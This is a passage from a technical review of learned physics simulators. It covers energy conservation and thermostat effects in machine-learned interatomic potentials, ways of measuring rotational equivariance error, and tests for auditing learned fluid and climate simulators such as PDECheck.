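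*Improving Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Simulators via Hamiltonian Dynamics* (Hoang, Trenta et al., 2026) applies port-Hamiltonian structure to graph simulators of complex systems, including ones with external forces. It reports better accuracy and stability than existing graph simulators. The design also adds a new training objective and a warm-up phase, so the reported gains can't be attributed to the Hamiltonian structure alone.

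The standard tests also give the network every position and momentum. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained on positions alone, estimating velocities from successive positions and using them in place of momenta. They report stable predictions for springs, pendulums and two- and three-body orbits. Their argument requires only that each velocity correspond to exactly one momentum. The earlier example of the folding robot arm shows that this condition is too weak to justify the substitution, but the problem doesn't arise in their tests because those systems have constant inertia. Measurement noise also makes the estimated velocities less accurate. If positions are measured at time intervals of 0.01 with independent errors of about 0.001, a velocity computed from the measurements just before and after a given one has an error of about 0.07.

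When the input is images, the state is uncertain because it has to be estimated. In experiments on rendered video, Wang and colleagues used an existing image-recognition network to estimate the state for their factored model. A single frame shows where the bodies are but not how fast they are moving. Reading states frame by frame gave an error of 0.62 on the reversed-gravity test, which fell to 0.096 when the program estimated momentum from the differences between frames. In another version, all the bodies looked alike, and a hand-written tracker sometimes confused them when they passed close together. The factored model then followed the reversed law in only one of three training runs, no better than an unstructured model, even though the built-in structure of its equations of motion had not changed.

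## Energy conservation tests in molecular simulation

Molecular dynamics is the main scientific use of learned simulators that ought to conserve energy. A program computes the force on every atom of a liquid, crystal or protein, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats. Simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. Some of the networks that supply the forces are conservative by construction and others aren't, so researchers can compare the two designs on real chemistry problems.

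The physics is known but takes a lot of computing. Quantum mechanics assigns an energy to every arrangement of atoms, and the force on each atom is the negative gradient of that energy. The usual approximation, density functional theory (DFT), needs about eight times as much computing when the number of atoms doubles. As Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) point out in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, a learned *interatomic potential* approximates this known law with less computing, whereas most machine learning deals with data whose laws are unknown. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore produce more training data by running DFT calculations. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models at Meta on about 500 million atomic structures.

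### Why some networks predict forces directly

Some networks output an energy and differentiate it to get *conservative forces*, which do no net work around any closed path. Others output *direct forces*, which are not guaranteed to have this property.

Predicting forces directly takes less computation than differentiating a predicted energy. Bigi and colleagues attribute the difference to matrix multiplications, which take up most of a network's running time. Computing the energy takes one multiplication per layer. Carrying the derivative back takes one more for a layer with fixed weights and two more for an attention layer, which multiplies two computed quantities together. Differentiation therefore increases the computation for forces by a factor of about two to three, and for training by a factor of about three. For 192 atoms of water, their conservative network took 19.4 milliseconds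 per step and its direct counterpart took 8.6.

Direct models sometimes have lower test errors too, which Lysogorskiy and colleagues attribute to the freedom to fit forces and energies separately. On the water data of Bigi and colleagues, however, the direct network's force error was almost 30% higher than the conservative network's. This may be partly because a conservative force depends on atoms in a wider region than a direct force from the same network. The gradient for one atom includes the energies of its neighbours, which depend on their own neighbours. Adding a third message-passing layer, which widens the region for both networks, cut the direct network's error by a quarter and the conservative network's by only a tenth.

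### Measuring how far forces are from conservative

If forces come from a smooth energy, moving atom A slightly to the right changes the upward force on atom B by exactly as much as moving B slightly upwards changes the rightward force on A. Both changes are the same second derivative of the energy. Let J be the matrix of all such changes, the *Jacobian* of the forces. For conservative forces J is symmetric. Bigi and colleagues therefore measure the asymmetry

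λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part.

They computed λ on water for four direct-force models. SOAP-BPNN-NC, an older and less accurate design, had 0.032. Two general-purpose models, Equiformer and ORB, had 0.017 and 0.015. PET-NC, a modern network that they trained only on water, had 0.004. (NC stands for non-conservative.)

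Even values this small can lead to large energy errors, as a simple example shows. A particle of mass 1 moves in the plane under the force (−x − cy, −y + cx), which combines a spring with a weak anticlockwise push. For small c, λ is almost exactly c. With c = 0.004, the value for PET-NC, a particle circling anticlockwise gains 2.5% in energy per circuit and doubles its energy in about 28 circuits. A particle circling clockwise loses energy, but any small anticlockwise part of its motion grows and eventually dominates.

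A single λ also averages over very different interactions. For pairs of atoms about 6 ångströms (6 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres) apart, the asymmetric part was about as large as the whole interaction. Slow, collective motions depend on these weak long-range interactions, so the asymmetry distorts them most.

Another check is to move atoms around a closed path and add up the work. When Bigi and colleagues rotated and deformed one water molecule and returned it to its starting position, the net work was zero to machine precision for the conservative models. For the direct models, it was 15 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) for ORB, 132 for PET-NC, −241 for Equiformer and −410 for SOAP-BPNN-NC. The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV. PET-NC did worse than ORB here despite its much smaller λ, because the result depends on the path chosen.

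### The constant-energy test

The more practical test is to simulate an isolated system with a fixed number of atoms, volume and total energy (the *NVE* setting) and look for drift. A direct-force model has no energy that matches its forces, so Bigi and colleagues tracked the *kinetic temperature*, the atoms' average kinetic energy expressed in degrees. In a correct simulation of water, this temperature fluctuates around its starting value.

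With PET-NC, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), or 7,000 degrees over a nanosecond if the rate held. With ORB, the rate was ten times higher. All the conservative models tested kept a stable temperature. PET-NC provides the fairer evidence because it was trained on this water data, whereas ORB was not. The two general-purpose direct models also heated graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium.

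Equiformer's λ was slightly higher than ORB's, yet its drift in water was about the same as PET-NC's. So λ gives only a rough idea of how fast a simulation will heat up, and finding the actual rate requires running it.

### What a thermostat hides

Most simulations run at constant temperature instead. A *thermostat* adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold a target temperature, which also removes spurious heat that the forces create. The average temperature then looks nearly right despite the energy drift, but a tester can find the drift by adding up the heat that the thermostat removes.

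Bigi and colleagues tested two kinds of thermostat, both set to 300 kelvin. A *local* thermostat applies random kicks and friction to each atom separately, while a *global* one rescales all velocities together. The time constant sets how quickly the thermostat acts. The table gives the error in the average temperature, in degrees.

| Thermostat | Time constant (femtoseconds) | PET-NC | ORB |
|---|---|---|---|
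| Local | 1,000 | +12.8 | +51.0 |
| Local | 100 | +1.4 | +4.2 |
| Local | 10 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Global, all atoms | 10 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Global, hydrogen only | 10 | −4.4 | +36.2 |
| Global, oxygen only | 10 | +9.9 | −70.5 |

The local thermostat's temperature error can be estimated roughly by multiplying the heating rate by the time constant. For PET-NC, 7 degrees per picosecond times one picosecond gives 7 degrees, and the actual error was 12.8. Making the thermostat ten times faster cuts the error about tenfold. However, the thermostat's kicks and friction slow the molecules' diffusion, by a factor of about 1.5 at a time constant of 100 femtoseconds and 5 at 10 femtoseconds. The simulation then has to run that much longer to sample the same variety of arrangements, which can take more computing time than direct forces save.

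A global thermostat hardly disturbs diffusion, and it brought the average temperature to within about a degree of the target. But it can't correct for forces that heat one kind of atom and cool another. In water simulated with ORB, the hydrogen atoms were at 63 °C and the oxygen atoms at −44 °C. The two temperatures are equal in real water at equilibrium, and they agreed to within about a degree in the simulation with the conservative version of PET.

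Rescaling the velocities at every step to hold the total energy constant has the same flaw. The run always passes an energy check because the rescaling fixes the energy, just as the correction guaranteed the rainfall check in the atmosphere model, but different elements drift to different temperatures. A more elaborate thermostat that mainly damps fast motions did even worse, with average temperatures of 524 kelvin for PET-NC and 1,182 kelvin for ORB, because it barely damps the slow motions, where the forces are least conservative.

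### Using both kinds of force

Bigi and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which uses direct forces at every step and corrects them with conservative forces every few steps. Their network has two outputs, an energy, whose gradient gives the conservative force f_C, and a direct force f_D. With a correction every eighth step, the program works as follows:

1. Change each momentum by 8(f_C − f_D) times half the step length.
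2. Take eight ordinary steps with f_D.
3. Apply the correction in step 1 again, using forces at the new positions.

If the forces change little over the eight steps, the direct parts cancel and the total change in momentum is the same as with f_C alone. In tests, this method took 18–19% more time than direct forces alone, whereas using conservative forces at every step took 92% more. The temperature was stable in the constant-energy test, and under the global thermostat the hydrogen and oxygen temperatures both stayed within about 0.1 degrees of the target.

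A correction every sixteenth step would have cut the extra time to about 5%, but those runs became unstable because the widely spaced corrections resonated with the atoms' fast vibrations. The combined step is generally not symplectic when the direct force isn't a gradient. The evidence that the eight-step version works therefore comes from these runs, and anyone using it on a new material should repeat the test.

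Another kind of hybrid uses an accurate potential for the few atoms that matter most, such as those at the tip of a crack, and a fast potential for the rest. Immel, Drautz and Sutmann (2025), in *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials*, show that blending the two sets of forces breaks conservation of energy and momentum, even though each potential is conservative on its own. The blending weights change as an atom moves from one treatment to the other, and the blended forces leave out the effect of that change on the energy. Blending the energies first and then differentiating to get the forces includes this effect. In a tungsten simulation, this method conserved momentum to numerical precision and energy up to the error from finite time steps.

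### Smooth energies and better predictions

Differentiating an energy isn't enough if the energy is rough. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, use a theorem about the Verlet integrator, the standard one in molecular dynamics. For a step length Δt and a total time T, the change in energy is at most

C Δt² + C_N Δtᴺ T.

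The first term is a fluctuation that doesn't grow, and the second is the drift. N is the number of bounded, continuous derivatives the energy has, and C_N depends on how large they are. A very smooth energy allows a large N and so a tiny drift, for the same reason that the modified Hamiltonian required a smooth H.

Many networks save time by considering only, say, the 20 nearest neighbours of each atom. The 20th and 21st neighbours swap places many times in a long simulation, and each swap can make the predicted energy jump. The force is the slope of the energy on either side of the jump and doesn't include the jump itself, so the atoms keep their kinetic energy and the total energy changes by the size of the jump.

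Fu and colleagues designed a network called eSEN to avoid such problems. They changed one feature at a time and ran constant-energy simulations of 100 picoseconds each, 81 on inorganic materials and 7 on organic molecules. None of the systems came from the training data. The *envelope* in the table is a function that smoothly reduces an atom's influence to zero at the cutoff distance. Distance functions convert the distance between two atoms into inputs for the network, and using more of them lets the network represent finer variations in the energy.

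| Version of eSEN | Force error, materials (meV/Å) | Force error, molecules (meV/Å) | Conserved energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Direct forces | 43.6 | 11.0 | No |
| Limited number of neighbours | 44.1 | 6.5 | No |
| No envelope | 44.7 | 6.3 | No |
| 512 distance functions instead of 10 | 48.3 | 5.4 | Molecules only |

On materials, the direct-force version had the lowest force error in the table but did not conserve energy. Limiting the number of neighbours or leaving out the envelope barely changed the errors but broke energy conservation. A developer looking only at test errors would have had no reason to prefer the standard version. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) found the same with another architecture. Energy drifted with direct forces and with gradient forces that used an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, but not with gradient forces that used a differentiable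 rule.

Fu and colleagues also argue that passing this test makes a model's test error a better guide to its usefulness. Their main example is thermal conductivity, which depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy. Its error score, κ_SRME, ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The direct-force model eqV2 had a smaller energy error on test crystals than the conservative model MACE-MP-0 (36 vs. 57 meV per atom), but a much worse conductivity score (1.68 vs. 0.65). Among models that passed the test, including variants of eSEN, a lower energy error was associated with more accurate predictions of conductivity and vibrational entropy. eSEN scored 0.34 on conductivity and also had the best F1 score for identifying stable crystals, 0.831 out of 1. Earlier models trained on the same data had excelled at one of these tasks but not both.

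The poor scores come partly from how second derivatives are estimated, not only from non-conservative forces. Researchers move an atom slightly and divide the change in force by the distance moved, so roughness in the forces causes larger errors when the distance is small. Fu and colleagues increased the distance from 0.01 to 0.2 ångströms, which did not make the forces any more conservative, and the entropy error of a direct-force ORB model fell from 476 to 34 J/K/mol, compared with 13 for eSEN.

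### The case for direct forces

Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025), who developed ORB, accept that direct forces don't conserve energy but dispute how much that matters. In *Orb-v3*, they argue that the choice between direct and conservative forces "may ultimately be workflow-dependent", and they released both kinds of model. They point out that most quantities experimenters measure are calculated from simulations at constant temperature or pressure, and that only some calculations need constant energy. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) also advises against judging simulations with a thermostat by constant-energy tests alone.

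The main argument for direct models is speed. For 1,000 atoms, the fastest direct model ran 217 steps per second, while the most accurate conservative model ran 28. Some of that gap comes from limiting the number of neighbours, but predicting forces directly was by itself four to five times faster, compared with the usual two to three. The fastest direct model also handled 100,000 atoms in under half a second on one graphics processor, while the conservative versions ran out of memory.

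The conductivity results show that a model can fail the constant-energy test and still predict a sensitive property well. The previous direct-force ORB scored 1.73 (lower is better), but a direct Orb-v3 model scored 0.35, better than the conservative MACE-MPA-0 at 0.41. The conservative Orb-v3 did better still, at 0.21, and the direct model had been trained on its predictions. When trained on the original data instead, the direct model had overfitted the forces and struggled with higher derivatives. Another direct version, trained on a larger dataset without the conservative model's predictions, scored 0.47.

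Rhodes and colleagues also simulated an enzyme in water (over 20,000 atoms) for more than 700 picoseconds. The enzyme was unlike anything in the training data, and its structure stayed close to the experimental one. This is evidence against the claim in *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) that direct-force models are limited to runs too short for realistic use. But the simulation used a local thermostat, which would have removed spurious heat as it arose. A stable structure is good evidence that the forces are reasonable, but not much evidence about whether diffusion or reaction rates are right.

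Bigi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models and datasets grow, since a model that fit conservative forces perfectly would be conservative. They also cite a contrary result for MD-ET, an unconstrained transformer whose violations grew with the size of the simulated system.

### What the leading models do

To save time, most developers of leading models now begin training with a network that outputs forces directly, then remove that output and continue training with conservative forces, which are computed from the gradient of the energy. Fu and colleagues trained eSEN this way, with 60 passes through the data in the first stage and 40 in the second. The model reached a lower error than one trained for 100 passes with conservative forces alone, and training took 40% less time. In the water experiments of Bigi and colleagues, the two-stage method took about a third of the usual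 training time.

Wood and colleagues used the same two stages for UMA. The small and medium models, including a small version added in March 2026, are conservative and pass a constant-energy test reported in its own column of the results. The largest model, UMA-L, still predicts forces directly, but they present it as a proof of principle. Orb-v3 has both conservative and direct-force versions. Its developers recommend the conservative model with no neighbour limit for constant-energy work because it was the only version whose energy didn't drift. The conservative model with a limit of 20 neighbours drifted, as expected from the eSEN experiments.

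The direct-force models that did badly in the tests above came from the second version of Equiformer. In *EquiformerV3*, Liao, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) added a smooth cutoff and a new activation function so that the network could run energy-conserving simulations, and they report conductivity errors 18–31% lower than eSEN's. *MCSA* (2026), which builds on that network, describes the two-stage method as the existing practice and reports that it used 1,680 GPU-hours with direct forces and 961 with gradients.

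Benchmarks have probably encouraged the shift away from direct forces. Matbench Discovery, the main public ranking, now gives thermal conductivity 40% of its combined score. By the formula in Lysogorskiy et al., the direct-force model eqV2-M scores 0.05 out of a possible 0.4 for thermal conductivity and eSEN scores 0.37, although the two are almost equal at identifying stable crystals. EquiformerV3 was among the highest-scoring of 62 models on 15 November 2026. The ranking covers only bulk inorganic crystals, so it doesn't show how well models handle liquids or molecules. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) notes that several recent leading models still use direct forces in training, simulation or both.

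### What a conserving simulation can still get wrong

A simulator can pass a constant-energy test even if the energy it learned is wrong. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) shows this for a pair of atoms with a known energy. The test moves one atom along the bond and compares the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy. A model with a wrong energy and matching forces scored a perfect 1.00. A second model with the correct energy but the first model's forces scored 0.43. Both models would produce the same incorrect motion in a simulation.

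*The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) analyses a conservative model whose force is correct at one arrangement of the atoms. If the curvature of the model's energy is wrong there, the true energy changes as the atoms move away, by an amount that depends on their direction. A tester can detect this only by recomputing some arrangements with DFT, the slow calculation that the model was meant to replace.

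Tests also cover only what happens while they run. The 88 eSEN simulations total 8.8 nanoseconds, so a chemical reaction that occurs on average once per microsecond would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in even one of them. The tests could easily miss an error in the energies along that reaction's path.

A network that matches DFT perfectly can still be physically wrong. Bigi and colleagues note that the version of DFT used to generate ORB's training data is known to make liquid water far too ordered. A conservative network that reproduced it exactly would make the same error and still pass every test in this section.

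## Symmetry learned from data compared with symmetry built in

PET, one of the networks in the molecular tests above, has no built-in rotation symmetry. Its developers rely on *data augmentation*, randomly rotating each training example together with its correct forces so that the network trains on molecules in many orientations. Networks trained this way usually become nearly equivariant, and the remaining asymmetry is a small part of their prediction error. But in a long simulation without a thermostat, even a very small asymmetry can add energy step after step.

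### Measuring the equivariance error

Take a molecule, rotate it, run the network, and rotate the predicted forces back. An equivariant network gives the same answer whatever the rotation. For any other network the answers scatter, and the *equivariance error* A is the size of the scatter, meaning the root-mean-square distance of the back-rotated predictions from their average over all rotations. For a network f, an input x and rotations g, Domina and colleagues show that

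A² = average of ‖f(g·x)‖² − ‖average of g⁻¹·f(g·x)‖².

This is the rule that a variance equals the mean square minus the square of the mean. The mean square can be computed from the raw predictions because rotating a prediction back does not change its length.

Suppose a network predicts the correct forces F but always adds an eastward push of size c. After the back-rotation, the push points in a different direction each time, so the pushes cancel in the average, which is F, and A = c. If the network instead doubles every force, A is zero, because doubled forces still rotate correctly. So A measures only asymmetry, and an auditor can compute it without knowing the correct forces.

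A program can't try every rotation, so Domina and colleagues use a grid of them, with a standard set of points on the sphere for two of the angles and evenly spaced values for the third. The grid gives the exact average if the output varies with orientation no faster than a chosen limit. They also include mirror images. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, sampled rotations at random and found that five to ten were enough for a stable estimate on their molecular tasks.

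A related measure for small transformations, the *Lie derivative*, is the rate at which the back-rotated prediction changes as the rotation angle increases from zero. Domina and colleagues note that the chain rule splits it into contributions from each layer, which shows where in the network the symmetry breaks. It can't detect a failure under reflection, because no series of small rotations turns an object into its mirror image. For a learned potential energy, the Lie derivative is, apart from its sign, the spurious net torque on the molecule. A simulator that differentiates an approximately invariant energy therefore doesn't quite conserve angular momentum, though it still conserves that energy, apart from time-stepping error.

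### How much asymmetry remains after training

A mean squared error loss is exactly the sum of A² and the error of the rotation-averaged prediction. Shen and colleagues used this to calculate what share of a network's loss comes from imperfect symmetry. They trained three networks without full rotation symmetry: EScAIP, which predicts forces on atoms; Proteína, which generates protein structures; and VoxMol, which removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. In all three, the share fell to about 2% or less of the loss on held-out data within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. This early fall hardly depended on the size of the network or the training set, even with only 500 molecules.

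Shen and colleagues explain the speed by showing that symmetry is easier to learn than chemistry. Early in EScAIP's training, the symmetry part of the loss was about 1,000 times better conditioned than the rest. Its curvature varied much less from one direction to another, which makes gradient descent more efficient.

The symmetry error's share often rose again later, because the main error kept falling while the symmetry error levelled off. It was 5–10% for VoxMol after 50,000 steps, measured only for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and up to 6% for Proteína at some noise levels after a million steps. EScAIP finished at only 0.006%, but it is an easy case because its internal features don't change under rotation. Only its last layer, which has separate weights for the x, y and z directions, can break the symmetry. If those three sets of weights were equal, the network would be exactly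 equivariant.

Domina and colleagues trained a PET model on a varied set of molecules and materials and compared A with the model's total error on each test structure. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for direct forces and 26% for direct stress (the internal forces that stretch or squeeze the simulated cell). These are ratios of sizes, whereas the 2% from Shen and colleagues is a ratio of squares. Squaring the medians gives roughly 1%, 10% and 7%.

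### Locating and reducing the remainder

To identify the remaining asymmetry, Domina and colleagues split the output into components according to how quickly they vary as the molecule turns, much as one splits a sound into frequencies. A correct energy has only a component of order 0, which doesn't vary at all. A correct force has only order 1, and a correct stress has only orders 0 and 2. Components of any other order are errors. The same analysis of the inner layers showed that PET's attention layers create many unwanted components, which the final layer has to filter out. The analysis also showed that the order-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes through the data, so the stress had less time to improve.

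The final layer is linear, so its best weights have an exact formula even when the loss includes a penalty on A². Finding them takes about as much computing as running the network once on each training structure in every orientation of the grid. Using these weights roughly halved the equivariance error for one component of the stress and raised the prediction error by less than 1%. The other outputs improved only a little, which suggests that augmentation had already achieved most of the improvement possible from this layer.

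Augmentation worked less well for higher-order quantities. When Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict an order-8 component of molecules' electron density, it learned nothing in 2,000 passes through the data and predicted zero. Its equivariance error still fell during training, because a prediction of zero is perfectly equivariant. Giving the network directional inputs of order 4 or 8 solved the problem, but order 2 was not enough. A falling equivariance error is therefore not evidence of progress unless the prediction error is falling too.

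### MD-ET: accurate forces and runaway energy

In *How simple can you go?*, Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of a simulator with almost no built-in physics. Their network, MD-ET, is a general-purpose transformer with a few added input layers for molecules. It predicts forces directly and has no built-in rotation symmetry. They trained it on about 30 million molecular structures, using two randomly rotated or reflected copies of each.

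MD-ET's average force error on test structures was 29.9 meV/Å, lower than that of two equivariant networks trained on the same database, SpookyNet (32.1) and PaiNN (42.5). After fine-tuning, MD-ET's error on a standard set of four small molecules was 2.6 meV/Å, higher than the 1.6 of the equivariant network NequIP, but it ran about 18 times as fast. All of MD-ET's simulations of these molecules, which used a thermostat, stayed stable for the full 300 picoseconds.

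The equivariance error was 0.058 kcal/mol/Å on training structures and 0.060 kcal/mol/Å (about 2.6 meV/Å) on test structures, far below typical forces between atoms. Eissler and colleagues then tested alkanes and cumulenes, two families of carbon chains, with up to 16 carbon atoms. The error grew as the molecules became larger and less like the training data.

Part of that growth came from rounding error. SpookyNet is exactly equivariant by construction, so only rounding can make its predictions asymmetric, yet its equivariance error also rose with molecule size. The first runs used single precision, which keeps about 7 significant digits. When Eissler and colleagues reran the same MD-ET weights in double precision, which keeps about 16, the range of force strengths across orientations shrank more than tenfold for larger molecules. An auditor can therefore separate the two causes by rerunning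 a model in double precision, which nearly eliminates asymmetry from rounding but leaves learned asymmetry in place.

In MD-ET some did remain. The network predicted slightly stronger forces for one half of all orientations than for the other. To see whether this mattered, Eissler and colleagues ran constant-energy simulations of the eight straight-chain alkanes from methane to octane:

- In single precision, energy stayed roughly constant for some small molecules but ran away for larger ones until the simulation broke down.
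- In double precision, six of the eight simulations were stable.
- In double precision with a new random rotation of the input at every step, and the reverse rotation applied to the forces, all eight were stable.

MD-ET still failed on many other structures, and among the cumulenes only very small ones tended to stay stable. The asymmetry λ of the force Jacobian didn't predict the failures, since it was slightly lower for larger molecules. Eissler and colleagues suspect that larger molecules are more sensitive to accumulated errors.

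With a thermostat, the errors had little visible effect. Over a nanosecond, octane's vibration spectrum was nearly the same for SpookyNet and for MD-ET in either precision. Over 50 nanoseconds of simulating alanine dipeptide, a small peptide, there was no significant difference between MD-ET and a version of the same network with conservative forces. Eissler and colleagues suggest that direct forces are usable for such measurements if the thermostat removes little heat, but they tested too few systems to say how little.

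### How a directional bias becomes energy drift

A network might model two atoms as joined by a spring that is 0.1% stiffer when it points north than when it points east. If the spring stretches while pointing east, turns north, and then contracts, the contraction returns 0.1% more energy than the stretching used. Turning takes no work because the force acts along the spring. If the molecule's vibration stays synchronized with its rotation in this way, the vibrational energy doubles in about 700 cycles and grows by a factor of about 22,000 in 10,000 cycles. With the opposite timing, the vibration dies away.

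Random rotations help because they stop the bias from pushing the same way for many steps in a row, and random gains and losses of energy mostly cancel, as they did for the mass on a spring. They don't remove the error from any single step, and random pushes still add energy, as the free particle showed, though far more slowly than a steady bias does. They also don't make the forces conservative. Even forces averaged exactly over all rotations can do net work around a closed path, which may be why some molecules remained unstable.

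### Does built-in symmetry still pay with more data and computing?

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) used simulated collisions between rigid objects to test whether large datasets make equivariant designs unnecessary. They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict where the objects would be at the next time step, with compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At every budget, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary one's.

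The gap was wider with little data, but augmentation closed it when the ordinary network trained for thousands of passes. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference. Brehmer and colleagues warn that they studied one task and two architectures, and counted theoretical operations instead of measuring running time. By their fitted curve, an ordinary network needs about 13 times as much computing to halve its loss, so an equivariant network that ran 13 times slower per operation would lose its advantage. In their experiments, networks with the same theoretical operation count differed in training time by up to about a factor of ten.

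Later work has not settled the question. Shen and colleagues cite equivariant networks that run 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because their code is less optimised. They argue that ordinary networks may therefore reach a lower loss in the same computing time. MD-ET's force errors on its main test set also favour ordinary networks. But EquiformerV3, one of the leaders in the Matbench Discovery ranking, is equivariant.

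Imperfect symmetry accounts for only about 2% of an ordinary network's loss, yet on a different task an equivariant network halved the loss. The two results also measure different things. The 2% is how much the loss would fall if a finished network's predictions were averaged over all rotations. An equivariant network never has to learn each interaction separately for each direction, so it may also learn the rest of the physics better. Shen and colleagues treat the share of loss due to imperfect symmetry as an estimate of what an equivariant design would save, leaving aside differences in efficiency. The collision results suggest that those differences can matter much more than the share.

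### Planning that works equally well in every direction

A planner may have to act in orientations that are missing from the training data. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves when a learned world model is equally accurate in all of them. The model has an encoder, which turns an observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which takes that list and an action and outputs the next list. The proof needs three conditions:

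1. The real dynamics have the symmetry.
2. The encoder and the predictor are both equivariant.
3. Rotating the scene changes the encoded list without changing its length.

Rotating a scene then rotates the predicted list and the correct list in the same way. Their difference keeps its length, so the one-step error is identical in every orientation, whatever the network's weights are. The same holds for a rollout of any number of steps.

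The planner must also be equivariant for the error of the resulting *plan* to stay the same. At each step of the task, it then chooses the rotated version of the action, and the world moves to the rotated version of the next state.

Wang tested this on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. Wang trained an equivariant network and an ordinary one on a limited range of orientations, then ran each of 48 tasks once in a familiar orientation and again in unfamiliar ones, with the same random seeds. The equivariant network missed the target angle by 7.28 degrees on average in every orientation, and its error on any one task varied by no more than 0.00005 degrees. The ordinary network, which had more than five times as many weights and was trained without augmentation, had an error 3.68 degrees larger in unfamiliar orientations (95% interval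 1.49 to 6.02).

The planner's symmetry was essential. In the main test, actions had the same maximum length in every direction. Wang also tried a planner with a square limit, which allows longer moves along the diagonals, and a search that treated the two axes separately. The equivariant model's results on individual tasks then changed by up to 34 degrees between orientations, although the average change was consistent with zero.

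Augmentation only partly closed the gap. In a separate planning comparison, the error of an ordinary network trained with augmentation was 7% higher in unfamiliar orientations, while the equivariant model's error did not change.

A model can be equally accurate in every orientation and still have large errors. On a three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's relative error was about 0.43 in every orientation, where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes. The first condition also has to be checked separately. For PushT, Wang checked that the simulator's behavior is unchanged by rotation away from the walls. In another test, which used recordings of a real robot arm, the equivariant model was again equally accurate in every orientation, while an ordinary network's error rose elevenfold. But that test rotated the recordings and not the arm, so it assumed the symmetry and couldn't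 show whether an arm mounted sideways would respond to its motors in the same way.

### A sampled average and a guarantee for every rotation

The average equivariance error can be low even when the error is large in a few orientations. Suppose a network is exact except in 1% of orientations, where its force is wrong by 1 unit. Its true equivariance error is about 0.1. A test with ten random rotations has a 90% chance of missing the bad region and measuring zero error, and with 100 rotations the chance is still 37%. A regular grid may also miss it, because the grid is exact only for outputs that vary slowly with orientation. A planner that searches over many actions may then select the states where the model's predictions are wrongly optimistic.

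Rahman and colleagues point out that neither augmentation nor a training penalty guarantees anything about a finished network's symmetry. Their single-layer bound, described earlier, does cover every transformation in the group. Averaging predictions over ten random rotations at run time cuts the typical scatter to about a third, but it takes ten times the computing and gives no guarantee. Turning every input to a standard orientation gives exact equivariance but risks the sudden jumps described earlier.

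Sampled rotations can support a guarantee if the auditor also knows how fast the back-rotated prediction can change. Suppose it changes by at most K per radian, and every possible rotation is within an angle δ of one that the auditor has tested. Then the departure from the unrotated prediction can't exceed the largest departure in the test plus Kδ. For K = 10 meV/Å per radian and δ = 0.1 radians, the untested rotations add at most 1 meV/Å. This bound covers only one molecule in one arrangement, whereas an equivariant architecture guarantees the symmetry for every input, up to rounding. The auditor also has to derive K from the network's weights, because an estimate from sampled orientations could miss a narrow region where the prediction changes faster.

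## Auditing fluid and climate simulators against known laws

A simulator of a fluid or the atmosphere predicts *fields*, such as the density, velocity or temperature in every cell of a grid. Energy is rarely constant in these systems, because viscosity turns motion into heat and sunlight warms the air. Mass must still balance, and an auditor can check this and several other laws from the predicted fields. Designers also build some of the laws into climate simulators. The tests catch real errors, but a simulator can pass most of them and still predict the wrong motion.

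### Turning laws into tests on a grid

The mass in any region can change only by flowing across the boundary or coming from a source. Shikhman (2026), in *A Diagnostic Software Suite for Auditing Learned PDE Simulators*, presents PDECheck, a program that measures how far a prediction departs from this rule. (PDE stands for partial differential equation, the kind of equation that governs fields.) The balance error is

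|change in mass + net outflow − sources| / starting mass.

If a region starts with 100 kg, loses 3 kg through its boundary and gains 1 kg from a source, it should end with 98 kg. A simulator that predicts 99 kg has a balance error of 1%. On a *periodic* grid, fluid that leaves on one side re-enters on the other, so the total mass can change only through sources.

PDECheck's energy test depends on the system. If the system conserves its energy E, any change is an error, and PDECheck reports |E₁ − E₀| / |E₀|. If the system can only lose energy, only an increase counts as an error, and PDECheck reports max(0, E₁ − E₀) / |E₀|. A simulator that loses energy much too fast therefore has a reported error of zero.

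Other tests apply to single snapshots. Density, pressure and water depth can't be negative. In an incompressible fluid, as much must flow into each cell as out of it, so the velocity field must have zero *divergence*. PDECheck divides the size of the divergence by the combined size of all the field's spatial derivatives. The field (sin y, sin x) scores 0, and (sin x, 0), which piles fluid up in some places and thins it out in others, scores 1.

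### One long step or two shorter ones

Some simulators take the length of the time step as an input. Write G(u, t) for the state such a simulator predicts a time t after state u. Predicting ten seconds ahead should give the same result as predicting four seconds ahead and then another six. The *composition test*, or semigroup test, measures the difference between

G(u, s + t) and G(G(u, s), t),

divided by the size of the direct prediction. It needs no true trajectory.

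The law behind the test holds only if the rules of motion don't change with time and the state contains everything that affects the future. One of the shallow-water datasets used with PDECheck stores the water's depth but not its velocity. Restarting from an intermediate depth discards the velocity, so part of any disagreement may come from the data rather than the network.

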